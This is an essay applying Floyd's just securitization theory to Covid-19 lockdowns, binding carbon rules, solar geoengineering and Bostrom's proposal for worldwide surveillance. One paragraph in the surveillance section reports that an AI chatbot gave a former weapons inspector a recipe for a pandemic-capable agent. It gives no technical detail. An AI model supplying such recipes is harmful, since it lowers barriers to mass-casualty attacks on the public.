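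School closures look worse in hindsight. In 2023, Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that children had lost about a third of a normal school year's learning, with larger losses among children from poorer families. Swedish researchers found no loss in reading among younger pupils, whose schools had stayed open. Closing schools was a reasonable precaution in March 2020, when nobody knew how much children spread the disease. By the autumn, governments had evidence that the virus rarely endangered children and that closures were hurting them. The necessity test requires a government to use the least harmful effective measures, so a long school closure in 2021 needed a much better justification than a short one in 2020.

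The first British lockdown passes the proportionality test on the evidence of March 2020, even though later research leaves its benefit over strong voluntary measures uncertain. In hindsight, it probably still passes if it saved tens of thousands of lives, but almost certainly fails if it saved 1,700. A government that repeated the policy today could not rely on the forecasts of March 2020 alone.

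### Governments that extended their power

Floyd notes that critics condemned the pandemic emergency measures of illiberal states because the real purpose was to legitimize the regime or extend its control over society. In Hungary, for example, parliament passed a law on March 30, 2020 that allowed Viktor Orbán's government to rule by decree with no fixed end date. The law also made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods that obstructed the response to the virus.

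The virus was a real threat in both Hungary and Greece, so only the other tests can distinguish the two cases. A missing end date is useful evidence about intentions, because a government that wants only to stop a disease loses little by having to ask parliament for an extension. The choice of powers is also useful evidence, because threatening critics with prison, unlike closing restaurants, does more to protect the government than to slow the virus.

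Floyd says that unjust securitization must end immediately, and an insincere government's securitization is unjust. Taken literally, this rule means that a government that locked down for selfish reasons would have to reopen everything in the middle of a deadly wave, harming its people because of its own bad motives. Her later work suggests a better answer, since it holds that even an unjust state may use emergency measures to protect innocent people. The government should drop the powers that serve only itself and keep those that the population needs. This requires judging the intention behind each measure separately, which Floyd's test for starting an emergency does not do.

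Democratic leaders also gave people reasons to doubt them. Johnson and Rishi Sunak, his finance minister, were both fined for attending a gathering that broke the lockdown rules. This was hypocritical, but it is poor evidence that the lockdown had a hidden purpose, because leaders can sincerely want to protect the public and still think they are exempt from the rules.

### How the emergencies ended

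The three democracies each put time limits on their emergency powers, though the limits worked differently.

| Country | Limit on emergency powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | Decrees lapse unless parliament ratifies them within 40 days | The government eased its first lockdown from May 2020 and imposed a second in November |
| Britain | Ministers had to review England's first lockdown rules every 21 days, and the rules expired after six months; the Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit | Ministers replaced the rules many times; most of the act's temporary powers had ended by March 2022 |
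| Sweden | A temporary pandemic law, in force from January 2021, had an expiry date | Parliament extended it, and it ended in spring 2022 |

Expiry clauses force somebody to make a decision, which is valuable when the public has stopped paying attention, but they do not guarantee a careful one. British MPs could vote every six months on whether to keep the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers, but only as a whole package. Ministers made the stay-at-home order under a 1984 public health law rather than the Coronavirus Act, and the House of Commons first debated the order in early May, almost six weeks after it took effect. The 1984 law has no expiry date, so a future government could use it again. In Greece, a government with a parliamentary majority could expect parliament to approve its decrees.

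Keeping a general power to act against epidemics does not breach Floyd's timing test, provided that nobody is using it. Otherwise no country could prepare for the next outbreak. The greater danger is what Loader describes as a ratchet, in which officials find new uses for powers they obtained for one threat. When Hungary's government gave up its first pandemic powers in June 2020, parliament made it easier to rule by decree in a future health emergency. In May 2022, as the pandemic emergency was about to end, the government declared a new one, citing the war in neighboring Ukraine. The war was real, but changing the justification just as emergency powers are about to expire is the pattern that the timing test should catch.

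Long emergencies are also hard to describe in the theory's terms. Stivas (2026) argues that the Copenhagen School's model of securitization does not explain protracted crises well, using the response to Covid-19 as an example. Governments tightened and loosened their rules several times over two years. One could treat each lockdown as a separate securitization, with its own tests, or treat the whole period as one. Judging each lockdown separately is fairer, because vaccines, better treatment and new variants kept changing both the danger and the alternatives. A lockdown that met the theory's tests before vaccination might fail them a year later.

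Ruskova (2022), in *The 'War' on COVID-19 and the Global Impact on Human Security*, writes that many of Floyd's criteria no longer held or had perhaps never been met, and that this was clear to scholars, officials and the public. Her claim is plausible for restrictions that continued after most vulnerable people had been vaccinated, but it is much too sweeping for the whole pandemic, because whether the criteria were met differed by country and by month.

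Few governments have done much to restore the relationships that the emergency damaged, which is the last of Floyd's tests. Public inquiries help, and so would extra teaching for the children who lost the most from school closures. People who feel that their leaders misled or mistreated them may be less willing to cooperate in the next pandemic, which could be deadlier.

### What the pandemic showed about the ethics of security

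Holland and Jarvis report that over half of Britain's population wanted more emergency measures than ministers had introduced. Scholars usually study securitization that begins with a leader persuading a reluctant public. Holland and Jarvis conclude that the Copenhagen School's preference for desecuritization reflects the experience of people in safe places, for whom danger is the exception. To someone who already lives with insecurity, an announcement that things are back to normal may be less trustworthy than a declaration of emergency.

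The main example is the "covid-secure" workplace. From May 2020, British employers could display a certificate saying they had met the government's guidelines, which emphasized handwashing, floor markings and plastic screens. Scientists later established that the virus spreads mainly through the air, so these measures gave less protection than the name implied. Low-paid workers still had to return to work in shared rooms. Floyd's tests for ending an emergency are better at identifying governments that end one too late than those that end one too early. Her account of the duty to securitize would still require protection if the threat remains and ordinary measures have failed, but it barely covers a government that merely declares a place safe.

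Holland and Jarvis also report that when the state told infected people and their contacts to isolate, about 70 percent of people said they intended to comply, but only around 42 percent did. People in deprived areas and those with dependent children were among the least likely to comply, and the government's support payments did not make up for lost wages. Other people called rule-breakers "covidiots", and in September 2020 the health secretary urged the public to report neighbors who failed to isolate.

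Full sick pay would have made isolation less harmful and more effective. Under the necessity test, a government that punished people for going to work without first replacing their wages was therefore not using the least harmful means. The case also exposes a gap in the proportionality test, which compares total good with total harm regardless of who suffers the harm. Two lockdowns could save the same number of lives and cause the same total harm, but one could spread that harm widely while the other left most of it to people in insecure jobs. Both would get the same result on Floyd's proportionality test.

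Thomas Diez, a political scientist at the University of Tübingen, distinguishes "progressive" securitization, which protects people wherever they live and leaves room for debate, from "regressive" securitization, which protects the nation and treats outsiders as the danger. He thinks the response to Covid-19 was mostly regressive. The virus threatened individuals in every country, but governments closed national borders, even within the European Union, although local restrictions around the worst outbreaks would have matched its spread more closely. Donald Trump called it a "Chinese virus". In Diez's view, New Zealand showed that a government could impose strict measures without such exclusionary language.

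Closing a border does not always have regressive effects, since New Zealand's closed border kept the virus out for long periods. But Diez is right that the choice of whom to protect shapes the measures. Floyd's theory can accommodate much of his point, because harm to foreigners counts against a border closure under her proportionality test. Diez also criticizes her for judging securitization only by its consequences and ignoring the process. That is unfair to her current theory, which includes intentions and rights, though she does not require public debate.

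New Zealand raises a harder problem for Floyd's definition. Kirk and McDonald (2021), in *The Politics of Exceptionalism*, compared how leaders in Britain, Australia and New Zealand justified lockdowns and border closures in March 2020. The measures were similarly extreme, but the justifications varied considerably, and New Zealand's government spoke more of managing risk than of a threat to survival. If the threat declaration Floyd requires must use the language of survival, her tests might apply to a British lockdown but not to an equally strict one in New Zealand. It would make more sense to infer the declaration from what a government does, so that confining a whole population to prevent mass death counts as declaring a threat.

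## Binding carbon rules and solar geoengineering

Climate change is unlikely to kill everyone, but for low-lying island states such as Tuvalu and the Maldives it is an existential threat in Floyd's sense. She has examined two emergency responses. One would force countries to cut their emissions. The other, solar geoengineering, would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, and a single state or a small group might do it without anyone else's agreement.

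### A compulsory emissions regime

The climate case in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* takes place in 2037, after wars and an epidemic linked to warming. Floyd's emergency response would set legally binding emissions limits for every member of the United Nations, enforced by a new body working with the Security Council. States that broke the rules would face heavy sanctions and could lose membership of international institutions. Governments would also need emergency powers at home, such as police checks on businesses, surveillance of people's energy use, and compulsory limits on driving and flying.

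In Floyd's account, ordinary politics looks much like the 2015 Paris Agreement. Each country sets its own target, other countries review it, and the main penalty for a weak or missed target is embarrassment. But Floyd also counts a treaty with centrally set, binding targets as ordinary politics. Her model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. So whether binding carbon rules count as securitization depends largely on how strict they are and how governments enforce them.

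Floyd would give ordinary climate policy 18 months or more to show that it can cut emissions enough to stabilize temperatures. The Paris Agreement has had eleven years, and emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025. *Solar Radiation Management*, a briefing from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, cites a United Nations forecast that warming will pass 1.5°C in the coming years and could peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. In November 2026 the UN climate conference in Antalya closed without adopting its main decision, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). The draft did not mention fossil fuels, and the European Union and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected to it.

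On Floyd's criterion, then, the Paris approach has failed. That failure alone does not oblige governments to impose the emergency regime, because they have not tried every milder measure. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Governments could negotiate a broader version, or tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, as the European Union began to do in 2026. Floyd does not expect governments to invent new measures before they securitize, but binding targets and carbon taxes on imports already exist.

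The regime would also have trouble passing the test of success. China, the United States and Russia produce about half of the world's carbon dioxide, and each can veto Security Council sanctions. The Council could probably punish only countries that emit much less, which would not stop the warming. If the three did agree to strict limits, an ordinary treaty backed by trade penalties might be enough to bring in most other countries. That is roughly how the Montreal Protocol succeeded. As Floyd notes, American chemical producers had already phased out the harmful substances and lobbied their government for international action. She adds that powerful states must not be able to push weaker ones into breaking the rules, for example by threatening to withdraw aid, but doesn't explain how the new body would prevent this.

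Monitoring people's energy use would probably fail the necessity test as well. A government can get most of the same emissions cuts by regulating power stations, carmakers and fuel suppliers, which are far fewer than households and have a weaker claim to privacy. But governments could end the regime, which is a large advantage. Once clean energy has replaced fossil fuels, they can lift the limits on driving and flying without sudden damage to the climate.

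### Just war theory without an aggressor

The best-studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, about 20 kilometers up. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree. Another method, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them whiter. Aerosol injection could lower global temperatures faster than any plausible cut in emissions. Climate models and past eruptions indicate that it could begin to do so within months, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the politics of the technology.

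Most scholars who write about geoengineering either design a system of global governance for it or want to ban it. Floyd asks what one state, or a few, may do without a global agreement. She thinks such action is more likely than an agreement, though she does not prefer it.

A few writers had already turned to just war theory for an answer, because it is meant for a world in which people have failed to do what they should. If every country had cut its emissions, nobody would have a reason to geoengineer. But standard just war theory permits war only in defense against aggression, and climate change has no aggressor who means to do harm. Geoengineering may do great damage, but it also isn't war, because it involves no combat or intentional killing. Floyd therefore treats it as securitization, which can respond to threats that nobody intends.

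She compares her theory with two others. The political scientists Elizabeth Chalecki and Lisa Ferrari call theirs "just geoengineering theory". The philosophers Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl argue that climate change amounts to an unjust war against its worst victims, who may defend themselves. They hope this prospect will push rich countries to cut emissions before anyone resorts to geoengineering.

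| Question | Chalecki and Ferrari (2018) | Fruh and Hedahl (2019) | Floyd (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad must the threat be? | Bad enough to pass a threshold, in lives or money, that each government sets in advance with climate experts | A state is about to disappear or become uninhabitable | It is sufficiently likely to destroy a just referent object or its essential character |
| Who may deploy? | A state with the approval of the UN Security Council | A threatened democracy that respects human rights, or another state at its request | Any capable actor that passes the tests, including a dictatorship or a private group |
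| What about last resort? | Deployment must not come first, but may be pre-emptive | Low-lying states have already reached it, because diplomacy has failed | It creates a duty to deploy, once less harmful measures have failed |

Floyd agrees with much of what Chalecki and Ferrari say about intentions and success. Her main objection is that their theory leaves the decision to the Security Council, which turns it back into a proposal for global governance and means it cannot say when a state may act alone. She also objects that a government could set its own threshold very low. The second objection is stronger. The first shows only that Chalecki and Ferrari answered a different question, and a theory may be right to forbid states from acting alone.

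Fruh and Hedahl answer Floyd's question, but she thinks they set the threshold too high, because few states will vanish or become uninhabitable, while many peoples may lose the way of life that defines them. Her example is the Saami of the Arctic, whose reindeer herding, language and culture depend on snow that is changing as the region warms. She also criticizes them for saying little about defense by others, which matters because the poorest island states probably could not pay for a program that has to run continuously.

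Floyd disagrees most sharply with Fruh and Hedahl about proportionality. Fruh and Hedahl think the harms of geoengineering would have to be immense to outweigh the loss of a state, and would accept overcooling India or overheating China. Floyd replies that they consider how badly each person suffers but not how many people do. Fiji, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and the Maldives together have about 1.6 million people, and she gives India's population as 1.3 billion, more than 800 Indians for every islander. She does not say whose interests should prevail, but holds that lesser harm to many can outweigh major harm to a few if the two are close enough in severity.

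Her own rule makes rescuing the islands even harder to justify, because a coalition that names the islands as its referent object may count only the good it does them. It would have to count in full any harm the cooling did in India, but could not count people in Pakistan whom the cooling saved from deadly heat. The coalition could avoid this by naming everyone warming threatens to the same degree, but only if it sincerely meant to protect them all.

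*Geoengineering as Defensive War* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, finds that treating climate change as an unjust war strains just war theory, partly because claims of self-defense can conflict. If an island state may cool the planet to save itself, a country that loses its monsoon as a result may claim the same right to stop the aircraft doing the cooling. Floyd's theory does not remove the conflict, because both countries could name a just referent object. Each would also have to show that its measure did more good than harm.

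### When deployment is permitted or required

Floyd argues that one state or a small group is permitted to deploy solar geoengineering if it passes her five tests for starting securitization, and that the usual rule of last resort determines when it must. A state that would be rescuing foreigners may still decline if the costs or risks to itself are too high. She bases the duty on the ordinary obligation to save strangers when one can do so without harming oneself, not on a theory of what rich countries owe poor ones.

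Floyd concludes that a state could have a duty to deploy solar geoengineering even against the wishes of the people it is trying to save. The Saami, one of her examples of a threatened people, oppose geoengineering. She expects some readers to find this conclusion paternalistic or even repugnant, and says that her findings make her uneasy too. She presents them partly as a warning about what will happen if countries do not cut emissions.

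Probably no deployment could meet her conditions today. Cooling the planet is easier than predicting the effects on rainfall. According to Lazard's volume, changing temperatures also changes the water cycle, and in some regions climate models differ on whether rainfall would rise or fall. Some of this uncertainty comes from flaws in the models that scientists may fix, but some comes from natural variation and would remain.

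This makes proportionality very hard to judge. Suppose half the models show 10 percent more rain in a farming region of 200 million people and the other half show 10 percent less. The average is no change, but the farmers would face an even chance of more flooding or more drought. A government that used that average in its calculation would leave out the whole risk. It would also struggle to compensate anyone later, since a drought after deployment might have happened anyway.

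### Sudden warming and the problem of stopping

Reflective particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a geoengineering program has to keep replacing them. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so if a program that was offsetting one degree of warming stopped abruptly, most of that warming would occur within a decade or two. Scientists call this termination shock. The world has recently been warming by about a quarter of a degree per decade, and farmers and ecosystems already have difficulty keeping up. A war, an economic collapse or a cyberattack could cause termination shock, and Floyd notes that rival powers might attack each other's facilities.

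She lists this danger, but her article applies only the tests for starting securitization. The tests for ending it are much harder to reconcile with geoengineering.

Just securitization theory permits a securitization to last until the threat is gone. Suppose the world stops adding carbon dioxide to the air when temperatures are half a degree too high, and geoengineering masks that half degree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming, so people would have to remove about 1.1 trillion tonnes before they could safely stop geoengineering. At 10 billion tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of what the world now emits, that would take 110 years. Few emergency powers have lasted a century, and the people who began this one would all be dead before it ended. If emissions continued,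 there would be no end date.

Just securitization theory requires an unjust securitization to end immediately. But if a government had deployed solar geoengineering for a bad reason, such as to keep selling oil, stopping immediately could do more harm than the program. The sensible reading is that the government must start winding the program down at once, over decades if necessary, and hand control to somebody more trustworthy. The wrongdoer would then have forced everyone else to continue what it began.

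Termination shock also weakens one of Floyd's safeguards. Her necessity test requires that the measures do less harm to the referent object than abandoning them would. Each year that emissions continue while geoengineering masks the warming, abandoning it becomes more dangerous, so the program passes this part of the test more easily the longer it runs, even if starting it was a terrible mistake. Governments should therefore consider how a program could end when deciding whether to begin it. A government that deployed without deep emissions cuts already under way could not honestly claim to have a plan for stopping, so geoengineering depends on the success of the carbon rules it might seem to replace.

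### The case for non-use and the case for research

The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement wants governments to rule the technology out in advance by refusing public funding, outdoor experiments, patents and deployment, and by opposing geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies. Frank Biermann and other scholars behind the proposal argue that the present world order cannot produce fair and effective control over the planet's temperature. There is some evidence for this, since the UN Environment Assembly has adopted neither of the two resolutions that countries have proposed on the subject.

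In November 2026 an international group led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, made a legal case for the same position. The group argues that geoengineering would make it easier to continue emitting, leave the oceans acidifying and commit later generations to maintaining it. International law requires states to take precautions, which ordinarily means not starting an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. The group says nobody can get that evidence safely for geoengineering, because a small test cannot show how a full program would affect rainfall and ecosystems, and a full program would show this only after people were already living with the effects.

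If that is right, deployment could almost never pass Floyd's tests, which require decisive evidence of the threat and a well-founded judgment that acting would do more good than harm. The argument is convincing for regional rainfall. It is weaker for questions that small experiments and volcanic eruptions can help to answer, such as how long particles stay in the atmosphere or whether they damage ozone. Precaution also does not settle whether to deploy if the alternative is very dangerous too. A country facing lethal heat waves has no safe option, and it might reasonably prefer an uncertain risk to a fairly certain one.

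Floyd thinks a ban on solar geoengineering research might well be immoral unless countries act together to cut emissions. She argues that if deployment could one day be a duty, so is the research that would make it possible. She recommends that the US government, including the Pentagon, invest in this research. One of her reasons is that China, India or a private group might otherwise become the most capable actor and undermine America's claim to world leadership. This is a poor reason by her own theory, in which securitization should benefit the people under threat, not the state that protects them.

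Her argument from duty is better, but she concedes that research makes deployment more likely, because the promise of a technical fix weakens the will to cut emissions. A duty to research therefore can't follow just from the possibility of a duty to deploy. The research itself has to do more good than harm. Building the aircraft is harder to defend on that standard than open studies of rainfall and termination shock, which probably meet it because they could show that deployment would be a mistake.

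Governments and investors have moved both towards and away from geoengineering since she wrote. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to the field, including small outdoor experiments. Florida and Louisiana banned geoengineering in the same year, as Tennessee had in 2024. Those laws can stop a launch within the state, but they do not protect its residents from particles released elsewhere. In May 2026 a working paper from the UN Environment Programme found that geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change, but recommended further research under global oversight. Wewerinke-Singh's group objects that helping to oversee research is no substitute for the power to decide.

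In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes as a hesitant coming-out for a deeply divided field. A French report from the same month, summarized in the Planetary Security Initiative's *From a climate tool to an instrument of power* (2026), finds that private actors are gaining influence. The best-funded company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles, and says it would deploy them only for governments. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026), which one of Stardust's founders co-wrote, argues that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. That may be right, but Stardust has a commercial interest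 in the conclusion because it sells such particles.

Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, reports that the US and Chinese governments have begun to frame changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security. This could make deploying solar geoengineering less safe, because states tend to keep security research secret, and other countries could not then check the evidence on rainfall.

### Why Floyd has no test of authority or consent

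Traditional just war theory lets only certain actors go to war, usually legitimate states. Floyd gives several reasons for dropping this rule. Securitization often has no enemy, so it matters less who carries it out. Even an illegitimate government has a duty to protect its own people. Few states are willing to take risks for strangers, so excluding dictatorships would leave threatened people with fewer rescuers. If China or Russia could save a sinking island state, she does not want the theory to forbid it.

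Private groups may act for the same reason, and may even have a duty to act if they alone have the means. Floyd has marine cloud brightening in mind, because a group could aim it at one region. A company that sprays particles on a government's orders only carries out the government's decision, and the government remains responsible for whether that decision was just.

Some just war theorists let non-state groups fight if the people they claim to defend have consented. Floyd rejects this requirement too. She thinks the tests of just referent and right intention already prevent actors from using other people's danger for their own ends. She also thinks consent protects the rescuer more than the victim, because people who agreed to a measure have little ground for complaint if it goes wrong. Finally, she argues that anyone with a good reason to refuse must think the threat is not real, the plan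 will not work, or it will do too much harm, and her other tests cover all three objections.

Neither of the last two arguments is persuasive. A patient who agrees to an operation can still complain if the surgeon is careless. People may also have a good reason to refuse that Floyd doesn't list, which is that the decision is theirs to make. She counts autonomy as a basic human need and uses it to explain why those who respond to a threat should be free to choose how. It is strange to give that freedom to the state carrying out the geoengineering but not to the people affected by it.

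In the symposium on Floyd's book, Ian Loader says that perhaps its most surprising omission is a test of whether the public sees securitization as legitimate. Researchers in his field treat legitimacy as central to police power. Floyd replies that her theory is about justified action, and that questions of fairness, participation and deliberation belong to theories of justice, which she does not claim to offer.

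### Black Lives Matter and the non-state actor

The best argument for leaving out authority comes from cases where the state is the danger. In *White Supremacy as an Existential Threat*, Jessica Wolfendale asks whether Black Lives Matter could justly securitize against white supremacy in the United States. She chose this case to test the theory and does not call for violence.

Wolfendale first has to show that Black Lives Matter is the kind of actor Floyd's theory covers. Floyd's own examples are small, organized groups, such as the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, which confronts whaling ships. Black Lives Matter is broad and loosely organized, but Wolfendale thinks its coordinated action to protect African Americans is enough for it to qualify. It does not have to prove that it represents all African Americans, because Floyd does not require that kind of authority.

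Wolfendale then argues that the state has failed in its duty of protection and is part of the threat. Police violence is the clearest example. She also points to court rulings and state laws that weakened the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and to bias training and body cameras that did not reduce the disproportionate use of force. If only legitimate authorities could take emergency action, the victims would have to wait for permission from the institutions that endanger them. Floyd accepts this use of her theory, which she probably could not have done if the theory had included a conventional authority test.

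But part of Wolfendale's argument does not apply to the climate. She thinks non-state groups will usually find it easier to meet the proportionality test because they have less power to do harm than states. Civil disobedience in one city mainly affects that city, but a successful geoengineering program would affect every country, whoever ran it. Many members of Black Lives Matter themselves face the danger they act against, whereas a billionaire who paid for aerosol injection could escape most of the consequences of both warming and a failed monsoon.

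### One actor and everyone's climate

Floyd's tests set out what an actor should consider, but each actor applies them for itself. This is dangerous when a single actor can change the outcome for everyone. Suppose that 20 states could each start a program, that deployment would do more harm than good, and that each state has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). All 20 may be sincere and careful, but the most optimistic one decides for the rest. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

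The number of actors with this power is uncertain. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (2019), explore whether private groups could do it with large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reported a Harvard finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the planet's temperature. That seems right for a lone billionaire, since the flights would have to continue for decades and governments could see and stop them. The finding is less reassuring about a large state or a coalition that others are afraid to confront.

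Requiring every country's consent would be too strict, because any oil exporter could then block a justified deployment, just as any permanent member of the Security Council could under Chalecki and Ferrari's proposal. A more modest rule would fit Floyd's theory better. It would require an actor to publish its evidence before deploying, let the countries at risk examine it, and answer their objections. If many informed governments still thought the program would do more harm than good, their disagreement would be evidence that the actor had misjudged proportionality. The rule would reduce the danger from a single overly optimistic actor without giving any country a veto. It would not settle disputes between countries that want cooling because of the heat and countries that refuse it because of its effect on their rainfall, if both have read the evidence correctly.

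## Worldwide surveillance to prevent mass-casualty technology

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that some future invention might let one person or a small group kill millions without great expense or decades of work, and that civilization might then survive only with far more intensive policing and much stronger global governance. Nobody appears to have applied Floyd's tests to this idea in print, so the verdicts that follow are not hers.

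### How the argument works

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot un-invent a technology once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball by luck rather than care.

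His main example is nuclear weapons, which turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce. Only nine states have these weapons. If anyone could have made one at home from common materials, keeping the method secret would have failed, because other physicists would soon have found it. Governments could not have removed the materials from every home and workshop, and the threat of punishment would not have stopped people willing to die, so many cities would have been destroyed.

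Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people today. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, so a world can be vulnerable without being at risk of extinction.

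He considers several milder solutions and finds that each covers only some of the dangers. Governments could slow the riskiest research, but somebody else might carry it out. They could reduce the number of people who want mass destruction, but he guesses that halving that number would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since some technologies might need only one willing user. That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop practically every attempt, and global governance strong enough to make every state provide such policing. States might also be tempted to use a new weapon themselves, and watching their citizens would not prevent that.

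### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyzes the recordings as they come in. If it detects something suspicious, an official at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and may ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both software and people monitor the officials for abuse.

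Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. At that price, monitoring 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

The system might also have to be built before the danger appears, because reliable worldwide surveillance would take many years to build, while a blogger could explain how to misuse a laboratory's result a week after it was published. Bostrom therefore considers building the system and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that somebody could later switch on for other purposes.

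He does not conclude that anyone should build it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance because they are already well known, but the few he mentions are serious: despots could protect themselves from rebellion, majorities could impose their views on everyone, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow an alternative.

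Some critics nonetheless read the paper as a call for total surveillance, partly because Bostrom featured the idea in public interviews. His defenders reply that these critics mistake a thought experiment for a policy proposal. The defenders are right about his conclusion, but he does say that the hypothesis gives a real reason to strengthen surveillance, which should make people view it more favorably than they otherwise would.

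### Whether an uninvented technology can be a threat

A technology can be an objective existential threat before it exists. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and soon had good reason to think a bomb might be possible, years before anyone built one. A government could in principle have decisive evidence that a particular technology would work, that people outside a few guarded institutions would soon have it, and that somebody would use it to kill on a vast scale. The technology would then meet Floyd's test of just reason, as would an asteroid still three years away.

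The vulnerable world hypothesis provides no such evidence. It concerns some invention at an unspecified time, so even if it were certainly true, the black ball could be ten years away or a thousand. Bostrom considers the question open, which also falls well short of decisive evidence. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to small groups.

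Bostrom's point about timing is the best reply. If good evidence may arrive only days before the catastrophe, a government that waits for it will be too late. Floyd's test could therefore have terrible consequences, but that does not make the evidence any better. The same reasoning would also support emergency powers against any danger someone could imagine arriving without notice. Governments can still prepare without emergency powers, for example by funding research into early warning.

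Engineered pandemics are a more specific danger, and there is better evidence for it. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, briefed officials next door to the White House in 2023. He brought test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and said that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson conclude that AI has lowered the barriers to engineering a pandemic. Casagrande was an expert, so his demonstration is weak evidence of what an untrained person could have done. But AI systems have improved enormously since 2023, so it is also a poor guide to what they make possible now.

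An engineered pandemic could kill a large part of a population, so the case for a just reason is plausible, though it depends on how likely an attack is. But this case would support only measures against pandemics, whereas Bostrom wants a general capacity to stop any black ball, including ones nobody has thought of.

The just referent test is easy to pass, since the people at risk are human beings. The right intention test is much harder, because nearly 200 governments would have to run the system and some would want it mainly to watch their opponents. Bostrom says his argument would also allow a single superpower to impose the system on everyone else. It would then be hard to tell whether that superpower was protecting humanity or pursuing dominance, which is the worry Hobson and Corry raise about security for the whole species. Even if the founders were sincere, a system built to last for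 generations would depend on successors whose motives nobody can assess.

### Counting the risk of tyranny

Bostrom suggests that surveillance could reduce crime, make policing cheaper and increase trust. Floyd's proportionality test excludes these benefits but includes every harm surveillance causes.

Whether the tags are justified depends almost entirely on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. Suppose an attack would kill 1.2 billion people and the tags would be certain to prevent it. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent per decade, the tags would save an expected 12 million lives per decade. About as many people die on the world's roads in that time, and few people would agree to wear a camera for life to abolish road deaths. If the chance were 50 percent per decade, the expected saving would be 600 million lives, and many people would put on the tag.

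Tyranny affects this calculation in two ways. First, a free country's system could fall into the wrong hands. If the chance of that were only 0.1 percent a year in each of 195 countries, it would happen in about nine or ten of them within 50 years. Second, and much more certain, dictatorships would have to adopt the system too, since Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack adequate safeguards if a single attack could kill billions. Many people already live under such governments, and from the first day it would be nearly impossible for them to organize a protest, hide a dissident or talk freely at home.

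Surveillance could also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Some people would probably become more hostile to a society that recorded everything they did, and a few of them might join the apocalyptic residual. Hanson warns more generally against relying too heavily on governance to solve the problem.

Leaving the system on standby would spare people most of the daily intrusion, but somebody could still switch it on. Bostrom suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse project in a crisis. This is possible, but frightened governments could also remove the safeguards, and the cameras would already be in place. He proposes designs in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can see a recording. These would help in a country with independent courts and a free press, but would do little where one party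 controls all the supposedly independent institutions.

On present evidence, universal surveillance fails the proportionality test. Strong evidence that an easily made weapon is imminent could change that, though surveillance would still harm people in dictatorships.

### What ordinary biosecurity can do

If anyone could make a mass-casualty weapon from common materials, the tags would easily pass Floyd's test of success, because nothing milder would work. But they might still not prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that 8,000 people each made one independent attempt, and that one success would be catastrophic. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000.

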